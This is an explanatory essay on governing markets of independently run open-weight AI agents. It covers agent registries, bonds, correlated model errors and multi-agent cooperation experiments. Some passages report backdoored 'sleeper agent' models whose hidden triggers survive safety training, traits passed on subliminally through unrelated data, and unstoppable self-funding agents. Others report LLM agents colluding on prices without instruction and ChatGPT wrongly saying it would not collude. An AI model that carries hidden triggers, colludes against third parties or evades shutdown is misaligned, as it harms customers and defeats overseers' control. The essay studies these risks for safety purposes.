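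The supplier's agent would first need an identity tied to a responsible operator. Chan and colleagues call this "identity binding" and compare it to a car's number plate. Someone checks who the operator is and then links the operator to the agent. The identity must belong to a particular running copy of the model, since thousands of operators may use the same model for different purposes. The supplier's name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only if the hospital takes legal action.

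*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes listing these identities in a central registry, where each agent has a cryptographic key that nobody can forge. An owner would have to prove its legal identity before its agent, or any agent that agent created, could trade. An earlier paper by Tomašev and colleagues, *Virtual Agent Economies*, discusses a less centralized method in which each owner controls its own identifier and collects signed credentials from others. For example, a marketplace could sign a statement that the supplier had completed 500 orders. The hospital could check the signature, but would rely on the statement only if it trusted that marketplace.

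Admission rules would determine what each registered agent may do. The supplier might register its agent as a seller, which would let it answer requests for quotes but not query the hospital's budget. A certificate could also state which tools the agent can use and how much it may do without human approval. The issuer could revoke the certificate.

Some of the groundwork for governing these interactions exists. The Linux Foundation already hosted A2A, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. But a shared protocol doesn't establish which identities deserve trust, and *Virtual Agent Economies* stresses that large agent markets would also need reliable authentication and billing.

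Logs would record what the agents agreed. Each entry could include a short code computed from the previous entry, so that the codes would no longer match if anyone altered an old entry. The codes would not show whether an entry was true in the first place, since a supplier could still record a shipment that it never sent.

If only 18,000 of the 20,000 pairs of gloves arrived, the hospital would file an incident report and ask for its money back. A "smart contract", a program that releases payment when certain conditions are met, could compare the delivery count with the order, but it couldn't judge whether the gloves were good enough. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using an AI judge for such questions. Because someone might manipulate it, they want independent bodies to supply and test the judges.

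Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, goes further and proposes using separate systems to write an agent's instructions, carry them out and judge the result. The design relies on a digital token connected with Ruan's own organisation, the NetX Foundation, and the working paper has not been peer reviewed. The paper illustrates how such a court might be built but doesn't show that one would work.

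The last part is a way to cut off a harmful agent. The registry could revoke its credentials and freeze its deposit. If the problem were spreading, automatic "circuit breakers" could slow the fastest agents or pause all nonessential trading until people understood it. The supplier would still have the model and could keep running its agent, but registered hospitals would no longer accept its messages.

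Chan and colleagues note that some of these parts are useful even if few people adopt them. The hospital can already, on its own, add human approval and a way to undo mistaken orders. But agent identities become useful only when other parties recognise them.

### How large a bond must be

A bond is money that an operator deposits before trading and loses if its agent cheats. Suppose a supplier can gain *g* by taking payment for gloves that it never sends, and has a probability *d* of being caught. If it then loses a bond *B*, its expected profit from cheating is *g* − *dB*. Cheating doesn't pay when

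*dB* > *g*, or *B* > *g*/*d*.

If cheating gains $1,000 and the chance of detection is 0.1, the bond must be more than $10,000. If better logs raised the chance of detection to 0.5, a bond of just over $2,000 would be enough.

The bond must also be large enough to cover every deal in progress. Suppose the supplier cheats 20 hospitals at once, for a total gain of $20,000, and each hospital has an independent 10% chance of catching it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With a single $10,000 bond, the supplier expects to lose about $8,800, less than the $20,000 it gains. The bond would have to exceed about $22,800 to make cheating unprofitable.

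Bonds could also help the two suppliers escape their trap. If both promise to have a person check every deal, either could gain $1 million a year by secretly breaking the promise. If inspectors would catch the breach half the time, each supplier needs to post a bond of more than $2 million so that cheating would lose money on average.

But large bonds hurt honest operators. If the judge wrongly blames an honest supplier in one deal out of 200, a $10,000 bond costs that supplier an average of $50 per deal. A supplier that earns $40 per deal would leave the market. Small companies may also be unable to set aside so much money.

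The formula is based on what the cheat gains rather than what the victim loses. A $10,000 bond might deter a $1,000 fraud but cover very little of the harm if the fraud forced a hospital to cancel operations. A bond also doesn't deter someone who wants to cause damage and doesn't care about the money.

### Reputation and cheap identities

Reputation may be a cheaper solution, but it won't deter cheating if new identities are cheap and hospitals trust newcomers as much as established suppliers. Hospitals could rate each supplier and avoid those with bad ratings. If a new identity costs $1, though, a cheat can take $1,000, abandon its identity and return under another name. It gains $999 each time, even if the hospitals catch it every time.

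It can also create 50 identities that buy from one another and leave positive reviews. This is a Sybil attack, which uses many false identities to undermine a system. Open-weight models make it easy to give each identity a working agent.

Hospitals could defend themselves by trusting newcomers less. If a new supplier had to give up $1,200 in profit on small trial orders before it could win a large one, replacing a reputation ruined by fraud would cost more than the supplier had gained from the fraud. But honest newcomers would lose the same $1,200, which would protect established suppliers from competition. If newcomers posted a bond instead, the honest ones would eventually get their money back.

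Tying each agent to a legal identity makes starting again harder, because a company can create a new key in seconds but not a new legal owner. But a cheat can still set up another company or pay someone to act as the owner. *Virtual Agent Economies* considers "proof of personhood", which establishes that an account belongs to a unique human being. Some systems do this through a network of people who vouch for one another, while Worldcoin scans the iris. This limits how many accounts each person can hold, but doesn't establish whether that person is honest.

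### Applying Ostrom's principles

Communities have long governed shared resources that have no single owner. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and identified eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tend to share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies these principles to AI, including open-weight models.

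It was hard to keep people from using the resources Ostrom studied, and each person's use left less for others. Open weights are also hard to keep people from using, but one hospital's copy doesn't leave less for another. Garrido-Merchán points out that the work of hosting, documenting and maintaining a model can still run short. In a market of agents, trust and human overseers' time can run short too. Ostrom's principles therefore apply quite differently to the weights and to the market.

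| Ostrom's principle | Weights that anyone can copy | A market of registered agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear limits on the resource and who may use it | Fails: anyone with a copy can use it | Works: the registry lists its members |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions and match benefits to contributions | Fails: users need not contribute | Can work: fees and bonds can vary with the risk |
| 3. A say in the rules for those affected | Weakened: operators can ignore rules that others agree | Depends on who runs the registry |
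| 4. Monitoring by people accountable to users | Fails: private copies are out of sight | Works for dealings that appear in the logs |
| 5. Penalties that increase with the offence | Fails: nobody can withdraw a copy | Can work: from a warning to a lost bond to exclusion |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Weakened: the other party may be impossible to find | Can work if members accept the judge |
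| 7. Official recognition of the right to organise | Survives: copying doesn't prevent people from forming an association | Works if the law permits the association |
| 8. Several levels of organisation for large systems | Weakened: no level can reach every copy | Can work: local registries can join larger ones |

The weights do not meet four of the principles at all, including those that let a community notice and punish abuse. A market of agents could satisfy most of them, but Garrido-Merchán considers graduated penalties among the least developed parts of AI commons. For example, when hospitals train a model together, they can often only expel a member that contributes bad data. In a market of agents, a registry could start by lowering the supplier's spending limit or requiring a larger bond.

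The eighth principle leads to what Ostrom called polycentric governance, in which several overlapping authorities share the work. For example, fifty hospitals might run a registry for medical suppliers, a national body might audit the registry, and an international standard might let foreign suppliers join. The hospitals would know their own market better than a distant regulator, and a mistake by one registry wouldn't affect every other market. But Ostrom's evidence came from communities with clear membership, so we can't assume that thousands of operators who have never met would cooperate as well.

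### Operators who stay outside

The main objection is that anyone can ignore the registry. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes two ways this could defeat governance. There may be no way to identify the person responsible for an agent, or that person may be known but unable to stop it.

The second problem has already arisen with Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the software continued to run. Hu and Rong also describe Spore.fun, where people launch agents that they can't then shut down. The agents hold their own cryptocurrency, pay for their own computing and create new agents.

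US sanctions on Tornado Cash sharply reduced its use, because companies that handled the money stopped dealing with the service. An agent registry would work the same way. It couldn't switch off an unregistered agent, but it could deprive the agent of customers, payments and insurance. How much this would affect the operator depends on the operator's goals.

| Operator outside the registry | What exclusion would cost | Would it deter? |
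|---|---|---|
| Glove supplier | Sales to every hospital that requires registration | Yes, if most hospitals require it |
| Someone with a personal assistant | Use of services that accept only registered agents | Probably, if registration is cheap |
| Fraudster | Easy access to trusting buyers | Partly: a fraudster can steal or borrow an identity |
| Criminal breaking into a hospital's network | Almost nothing, since the attack needs no one's consent | No |
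| Someone seeking help to make a pathogen | Nothing, if the model runs offline | No |

Hu and Rong conclude that rules for decentralised AI must be part of the infrastructure it uses, because laws and punishments may have no effect on it. This argument is strong for agents like those on Spore.fun, but weaker for the hospital and its supplier, which are ordinary organisations that a court can find. Such rules also don't help with the last row of the table, since a model on someone's own computer need not use any shared infrastructure. Governing interactions can make trade between agents safer, but it can't replace testing for abilities that are dangerous even without trade.

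### Who would control the gates

If hospitals, banks and suppliers all required registration, whoever ran the registry could put a company out of business by excluding it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their plan needs some central control and that powerful people, or even a patchwork AGI, might capture that control. The people who wanted many independent operators in order to spread power would then have concentrated it in the registry.

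Hu and Rong set four conditions for governing through protocols. The rules must have a legitimate source, be open to challenge, work transparently, and give no one arbitrary power over others. The demand for transparency conflicts with the plan to keep alarm thresholds secret. A supplier can't easily contest its suspension if the registry won't explain what triggered it. One compromise would be to publish the rules and the reasons for each suspension, and let independent auditors inspect the thresholds.

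None of the obvious candidates to run a registry is neutral. A government might exclude its critics. A cloud company might favour agents that run on its own servers. The Linux Foundation has experience with shared protocols, but it takes dues from large technology companies. A registry run by its members would come closer to Ostrom's third principle, though the two established glove suppliers might vote to keep out a third.

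Competing registries would reduce this danger, because a supplier that one registry treated unfairly could join another. Some registries might then lower their standards to attract members. But the hospital could refuse credentials from a careless registry, whereas it can't prevent a careless developer from releasing weights. This works only if the hospital can learn how often each registry's members cheat and has more than one good registry to choose from.

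Having different bodies admit suppliers and judge complaints would also help. If one registry did both and kept suppliers' forfeited bonds, it would earn money each time it found a supplier at fault. Tomašev and colleagues propose paying a forfeited bond to the victim or into an insurance fund, and having someone independent decide whether the agent was at fault.

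## Whether independently run models are really independent

The claim that many operators make AI resilient assumes that their models fail on different occasions, as does the hope that agents from different organisations will catch one another's mistakes. That assumption may not hold when the models derive from the same base model. For example, an outside judge may misread a disputed invoice exactly as the supplier's agent did if both run such derivatives.

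Suppose the hospital's purchasing model approves 5% of false invoices. The hospital adds a second model to check the first, and this one also misses 5%. If their errors are unrelated, a false invoice gets past both 0.25% of the time. The general formula is

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is each model's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. With ρ = 0.5, both models miss 2.6% of false invoices. The second check now removes only about half of the errors, instead of 95% of them.

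### How much comes from one family

By March 2026, Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the 2.04 billion downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, or 46%. Meta's Llama family had about half as many. In February 2026 alone, people and programs downloaded Qwen models 154 million times, more than twice as often as models from the next eight large developers combined.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) credits each copy's downloads to the developer of its original base model. By this count, Qwen's share of tracked language-model downloads rose from 7% in July 2024 to 29% in September 2025 and 51% in September 2026. The site is machine-run, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the trend matches Lambert and Brand's.

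An earlier and larger study, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), seems to point the other way. It covered 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, and found that concentration had fallen steeply. Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022, but by 2025 developers outside the top 20 had more than half. The study counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Some of its measures counted only downloads of models less than a year old, to reduce the effect of old software that keeps fetching old models.

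The two findings are compatible. Longpre and colleagues included models that generate images or classify text, which come from many small developers, while Lambert and Brand counted only prominent models that generate text. The earlier study also ended just as Qwen was overtaking Llama, and Longpre and colleagues warned that DeepSeek and Qwen might be starting a new consolidation. An agent like the hospital's needs a text model, so Lambert and Brand's figures are more relevant.

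Longpre and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. Four equal developers would give an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If Qwen has 51% of the market for text models, its share alone contributes 0.26, so that market is more concentrated than it would be with four equal developers, however the rest is divided.

In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen leads in downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but DeepSeek has 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosts, DeepSeek and Xiaomi models together processed 58% of the text that went through the leading open models in January 2026. A hospital with a small model and a bank with a large one may therefore have different base models, but two hospitals with small models quite possibly share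 one.

A developer's name doesn't always reveal a model's origin. Most American models above 100 billion parameters released from January to August 2026 build on Chinese models, according to *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), The AI Wire's machine-drafted summary of a review by Hugging Face.

### 151,000 derivatives or 300,000

The same review counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, as Constellation Research quotes it, and 82,506 of Google's models. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. A day after the review appeared, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives in an emailed statement, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

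The two counts probably cover different sets of models. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen". Applying the same ratio to the August figure gives about 270,000. The rest could be models on other sites, such as Alibaba's own hub, ModelScope, which Hugging Face's count leaves out. This is an inference from Hugging Face's figures, and Alibaba may have used another method.

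Even the lower number overstates the variety of models. The AI Wire reports that 28,531 Qwen derivatives are conversions to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. If the total of 151,448 includes them, almost a fifth of the derivatives are existing models in a different format, which provide no independent check on the originals. Lambert and Brand exclude such copies from their count of derivatives.

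Alibaba claims 3 billion downloads, while Hugging Face reports 2.045 billion for the first seven months of 2026. The figures differ because Alibaba counts downloads from every platform and Hugging Face counts only its own, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*.

Neither total shows how many people use Qwen. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says that its standard figures don't remove repeat downloads by the same user. One small model, which turns text into numbers for search engines, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. That is more than two-thirds of the total Longpre and colleagues found for all models over five years after removing repeats.

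Download counts also miss a great deal of use. Hugging Face acknowledges that it can't see private deployments or requests to hosted models (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*). For example, a Xiaomi model released in December 2025 was handling 27% of the open-model text on OpenRouter by January, with no comparable rise in downloads. To judge resilience, we would need to know what share of decisions depends on each base model, and none of these counts measures that.

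### Experiments on shared errors

Three studies from 2025 suggest that concentration is only part of the problem, because models from different developers also make related mistakes. If so, choosing different base models would help operators less than one might expect.

In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models", Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, models choosing at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design made more similar errors. However, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

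The 60% figure can't be used as ρ because it measures how often two models agree when both have failed, whereas ρ measures how often they fail together. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, models that all find the right answer will appear to share an error. This would affect the most accurate models most.

In "Artificial Hivemind", Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 real user requests that have no single right answer and compared the answers of many models. When they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Across their test questions, the average similarity between different models' answers was between 71% and 82%, on a scale that compares the meaning of sentences.

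Similar decisions by many models can cause trouble in a market. If 100 hospitals' agents all respond to a rumour of a shortage by doubling their orders, they create the shortage, even though each order was reasonable on its own. Similar answers aren't necessarily wrong, though, and it is harmless for models to use similar metaphors.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight", by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), reports that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. It also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If a hospital uses one model to check another, replacing a weak checker with a better one may catch more errors overall, but the errors that remain are more likely to be ones both models miss.

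All three studies mostly compared models as their developers had released them, on the same questions. Operators give their agents different instructions, tools and data, so agents at two hospitals could run identical weights and still fail on different days. The experiments may therefore overstate how closely agents' errors match in practice. They also used models from 2025 or earlier. If errors have continued to become more correlated as models become more capable, the correlation among the best models of late 2026 will be higher.

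### How many judgements a hundred operators provide

Suppose *n* operators each estimate something, such as next month's demand for gloves, and the errors all have the same variance σ², a measure of their typical size. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance σ²/*n*. If the average correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance is

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

The effective number of independent judgements is the number of truly independent operators whose average would be equally accurate:

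*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For 100 operators and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of independent operators, *n*ₑ, is 100/50.5, or about 2. For ρ = 0.1, it is 100/10.9, or about 9. Adding more operators barely helps because *n*ₑ can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a million operators with a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

We can use the formula to estimate how a wider choice of base models would affect *n*ₑ. Suppose, using invented figures, that errors have a correlation of 0.6 between operators with the same base model and 0.2 between the rest. If 69 of 100 operators share one base model, matching Qwen's share of new derivatives in February 2026, and the other 31 each use a different one, the average correlation is about 0.39 and *n*ₑ is 2.5. If the 100 operators were spread evenly over ten base models, *n*ₑ would rise to 4.1. Even if every operator trained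 its own model, *n*ₑ could not exceed five in this example, because all the models would still share some errors.

The formula applies to averages, so it is a poor guide to rare disasters. Models may have nearly unrelated errors on ordinary invoices but all fail on one that contains a particular phrase. Tests on ordinary invoices would then give a low ρ and a high *n*ₑ, even though an attacker who knew the phrase could make every model fail at once.

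### How a flaw passes to derivatives

A derivative starts with its base model's weights, including any flaws. If the hospital's old orders contain nothing that triggers a flaw, fine-tuning on them is unlikely to remove it. Most behaviour also survives compression. Merging dilutes a flaw but may not remove it.

The best-known evidence that hidden behaviour can survive further training is "Sleeper Agents", by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024). They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. One method, which searched for bad behaviour and trained against it, taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment is not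 evidence that any published model contains one.

A little fine-tuning removes a model's refusals because the people doing it know what they want to change and train against it directly. An operator can't do that with a flaw nobody has noticed. A derivative can therefore lose the safeguards of its base model and keep the hidden faults.

Models that share a base model can also pass on behaviour through data that looks unrelated to it. In "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They trained a second copy of the same base model on the numbers, and it named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. If hospitals that share a base model also train on one another's outputs, they may spread faults that they couldn't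 find by reading the data.

### Why a repair does not follow

The owner of an ordinary program can often replace a faulty software library and leave the rest of the program alone. A fine-tuned model has no such separate part, because what it learned from the base model and from the hospital is mixed together in the same weights. If Alibaba publishes a corrected Qwen model, the hospital has to fine-tune and test the new model from scratch. Some operators keep their changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, which makes updating easier. But the adapter was trained with the old weights and may work less well with the new ones.

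The tag that links a derivative to its parent on Hugging Face helps people trace models, but it doesn't deliver corrections. Many operators also don't get their copy from the original developer. The Stochastic Parrot found that 38% of Qwen's downloads in September 2026, and 70% of Mistral's, were of copies on other accounts. If 80% of these accounts update their copies, and 80% of the operators who use them then install the update, the correction reaches 64% of those operators.

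Old models also remain in use for a long time. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face in that year's review, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. Much of the downloading is probably done by automated software rather than through active use, but software that still fetches a model from 2022 will not pick up a correction that the model's developer published under a new name.

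### One fault and one repair

A fault in a closed model can reach every customer, but the developer can also fix it for all of them at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. It withdrew the update within days, and users didn't have to do anything.

Suppose a fault affects all 1,000 hospitals that rent a closed model, and the provider repairs it in three days. The total exposure is 3,000 hospital-days. Now suppose the hospitals run open-weight models instead, and the fault is in a base model that 690 of them share. If 80% of these hospitals repair their derivatives after 30 days and the rest leave them unrepaired for a year, the total over that year is about 67,000 hospital-days, three-quarters of it at the hospitals that made no repair. The closed model leads to less exposure unless its provider takes more than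 67 days to find and fix the fault.

The comparison changes if the fault arrives in a new version. The table shows how far different faults would spread.

| Fault | 1,000 operators sharing one base model | 1,000 operators spread over ten base models | 1,000 customers of one closed provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful new version | Reaches those who install it | Reaches at most about 100 | Reaches everyone, unless customers can stay on the old version |
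| A flaw in the model already in use | Affects nearly everyone; each operator must make the repair | Affects about 100; each must make the repair | Affects everyone; the provider can repair it for all |
| A mistake common to most models | Affects nearly everyone | Affects nearly everyone | Affects everyone; the provider can repair it for all |

Running models independently protects best against harmful changes, because nobody can force an operator to accept one. It protects much less against flaws the models had from the start.

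### A measurement that would settle the question

To find out how independent these systems are, researchers would need to test agents as operators run them, with the operators' own instructions, tools and fine-tuning. They could sample several hundred operators, weighted by the number of decisions their agents make, and give every agent the same tasks with known answers. Some tasks should be routine and others attacks, since the correlation between agents' errors may be very different for each. The operators would have to disclose their base models, at least confidentially, because their agents' messages may not reveal them.

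The test would not need to be very large. Suppose each agent fails 1% of the tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, two agents with independent errors would both fail an average of 0.1, while two agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would both fail about five. The difference would be easy to see when averaged over many pairs. Researchers could then compare pairs that share a base model with pairs that don't. They could also measure how quickly operators make repairs by counting how many had installed a published correction after 30, 90 and 365 days.

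If agents with different base models rarely failed together, governments and buyers could improve resilience by supporting more developers. If they failed together almost as often as agents with the same base model, more developers would add little resilience, and the hospital would do better to have a person or an ordinary program check each invoice against the order and the delivery record.

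## Whether loosely coordinated agents cooperate

Even if every operator chose a different base model, their agents would have to deal with one another, and agents that work well alone can do badly together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways this happens. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that harms someone outside the group, as when sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense.

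Two hospitals with separately run purchasing agents could experience miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Suppose they decide to order 40,000 pairs of gloves together to get a discount. One agent's instructions assume that the larger hospital places joint orders, while the other's assume that whoever suggested the order places it. Each agent waits for the other, and because of this miscoordination no gloves arrive. Conflict arises during a later shortage, when the supplier has just enough gloves for both hospitals. Each agent tries to buy extra in case the other does, so one hospital fills a storeroom while the other postpones operations. When the supplier auctions its next batch, both agents keep their bids low, which is collusion even if neither hospital asked for it, and the supplier gets much less than the gloves are worth to either hospital.

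Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because both arise from the agents' goals rather than from a lack of skill. Separate operators rarely have identical goals, so conflict and collusion matter more when models are run independently.

### Clashing conventions

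Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A third model described traffic scenes to both copies, which then chose what to do. The fine-tuned pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the fine-tuning.

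Each fine-tuned copy followed the rules it had learned, and they failed because they were put on the same road. Purchasing agents could misunderstand each other in a similar way if hospitals fine-tune them on their own records. One hospital's "case" of gloves might contain 1,000 gloves and another's 1,000 pairs. But purchasing agents usually have time to ask each other what a word means, whereas drivers may have only a second to react. The researchers also chose two conventions knowing they would clash, so the experiment is evidence that fine-tuning can cause miscoordination, but not that it usually does.

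### Sharing a limited supply

The best-known test of conflict is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see and discuss one another's catches, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

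The agents can each catch 10 tons a month forever, because the 50 tons left over grow back to 100. If each catches 12 tons instead, 40 tons remain and grow back to only 80. The next month's catch leaves 20 tons, which grow back to 40, and in the third month there aren't enough fish for each agent to catch 12 tons.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on this game and two others with the same mathematics, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. Each group had five copies of the same model. GPT-4o did best, but its groups lasted the full 12 months in only 8 of 15 runs. Groups of the best open-weight model, Qwen-110B, lasted that long in 3 of 15, and most of the other models used up the resource almost immediately. With only 15 runs, GPT-4o's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

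Discussion reduced overuse by 21%. The researchers also added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. This cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53% to 33%, although in some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. This test is the part of the study most relevant to independent operators, because any of them could give an agent selfish instructions.

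Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the collapses to poor reasoning about the future. If they are right, better models should do better, and a replication supports this. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) found that groups running DeepSeek-V3, a newer open-weight model, kept the fishery going for all 12 months in every run. Groups running GPT-4o-mini destroyed it in the first month, but they also lasted all 12 months when the researchers told the agents what would happen if everyone overfished.

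Curvo and colleagues also mixed two models in one group, which is closer to how separate operators would meet.

| Agents running DeepSeek-V3 | Agents running GPT-4o-mini | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |

The GPT-4o-mini agents caught too many fish in the first month, before anyone could talk. They reduced their catch after the DeepSeek agents proposed a limit, which saved the fishery if enough fish were left. But groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted an average of only 3.7 months, even though groups made up entirely of GPT-4-turbo agents lasted all 12. A model's score among copies of itself therefore poorly predicts how it will do in a group with other models.

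Scores also depend on the scenario. In one version, the agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish instead of catching fish. The mathematics was the same, but almost every model succeeded, including most of those that had failed at fishing. We can't assume that a model that manages fish well will manage another shared resource well.

Later studies do not show that newer models have solved the problem, and one provides evidence that some still fail. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a different game built on GovSim, so its results aren't comparable with the earlier scores. An average of 1.4 agents running GPT-5.4 Mini survived to the end of one version, and none survived two others.

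GovSim also leaves out many of the differences between real operators. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still gave all the agents in a team the same model, to keep their abilities equal. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that every GovSim agent has the same role and the same right to take from the pool. A supplier that owns the last gloves and can sell them elsewhere has a power that no agent in the original game has.

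### Large groups of strangers

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested larger groups with three newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to write both selfish strategies and strategies that served the group for three games, then turn them into computer programs. The programs played 20 rounds without communicating with or recognising one another.

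In one game, each agent can keep one unit of money or put it in a shared pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes, each agent gets two units, and if nobody does, each keeps one. But an agent in a group of *n* gets back only 2/*n* of its own contribution, which is half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Contributing therefore costs an agent more in a larger group.

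The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of someone whose agent had earned more. The table gives the agents' total earnings after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared pot | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
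| Using a shared stock | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation survived better in small groups because some of them happened to contain only cooperative agents. These groups earned so much that other users copied them. If half of all agents are cooperative, about one in 16 random groups of four will be entirely cooperative, but a random group of 64 almost never will be.

Copying also reduced variety. In two of the three games with groups of 64, selfish agents running GPT-5.4 Mini ended up with 65% and 80% of users. If operators mainly copy whoever earned the most last month, a market that starts with several base models could come to depend on one.

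This study is more relevant than most to independent operators, because it combines different models, selfish instructions and large groups. But real users don't change models whenever a neighbour earns more, and hospitals usually know who their suppliers are. The results are a warning particularly about anonymous markets, and they support registered identities more than keeping agents apart.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

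The most thorough evidence on collusion comes from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). In the study, two agents running GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. They could not send each other messages, and their instructions asked for long-term profit without mentioning collusion.

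The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, the level at which neither seller could earn more by changing its price alone. The set that repeated the importance of profit led to profits close to those of a monopoly. Prices were lower with the set that mentioned how lower prices attract customers.

Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause. Some of the agents' written plans warned against starting a price war. The researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with one of these warnings, and found that the agent set a higher price than before. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices over several periods, and to a price rise by raising them. This made undercutting less profitable, even without an agreement.

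More capable models have not removed the problem. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that emphasised profit. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. Sellers also cannot rely on a model to tell them whether using it would lead them to collude with other sellers. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, it said it would not.

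They also tested buyers, who are closer to the hospitals' purchasing agents. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed their bids up to roughly its full value. Each agent's average profit was 0.6% of the item's value when its instructions included a reminder that higher bids win more auctions, and 11.5% when they included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments. Two hospitals that included an ordinary sentence about saving money in their agents' instructions could therefore end up underpaying the supplier together.

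Using different models may weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), whose tests included the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, reports that pairs of similar agents kept prices high when they valued future profit, and that differences between the agents usually weakened this effect. But pairing a 14-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one could strengthen it, because the larger model kept its price high and the smaller one followed. Agents can also avoid competing on price by dividing the market, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), much as if one supplier sold only gloves and the other only masks.

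All these experiments used simple markets with a few fixed competitors. Collusion would be harder if a dozen suppliers sold gloves and new ones could enter. But Fish and colleagues note that agents colluded when the testing company Andon Labs let them communicate.

Some evidence comes from a real market, though it involves older pricing software rather than language models. Hammond and colleagues report that German petrol stations began to adopt such software widely in 2017, and that adoption raised margins by 28% in places with two competing stations. This makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as a quirk of simulated markets.

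### Harmless parts of a harmful task

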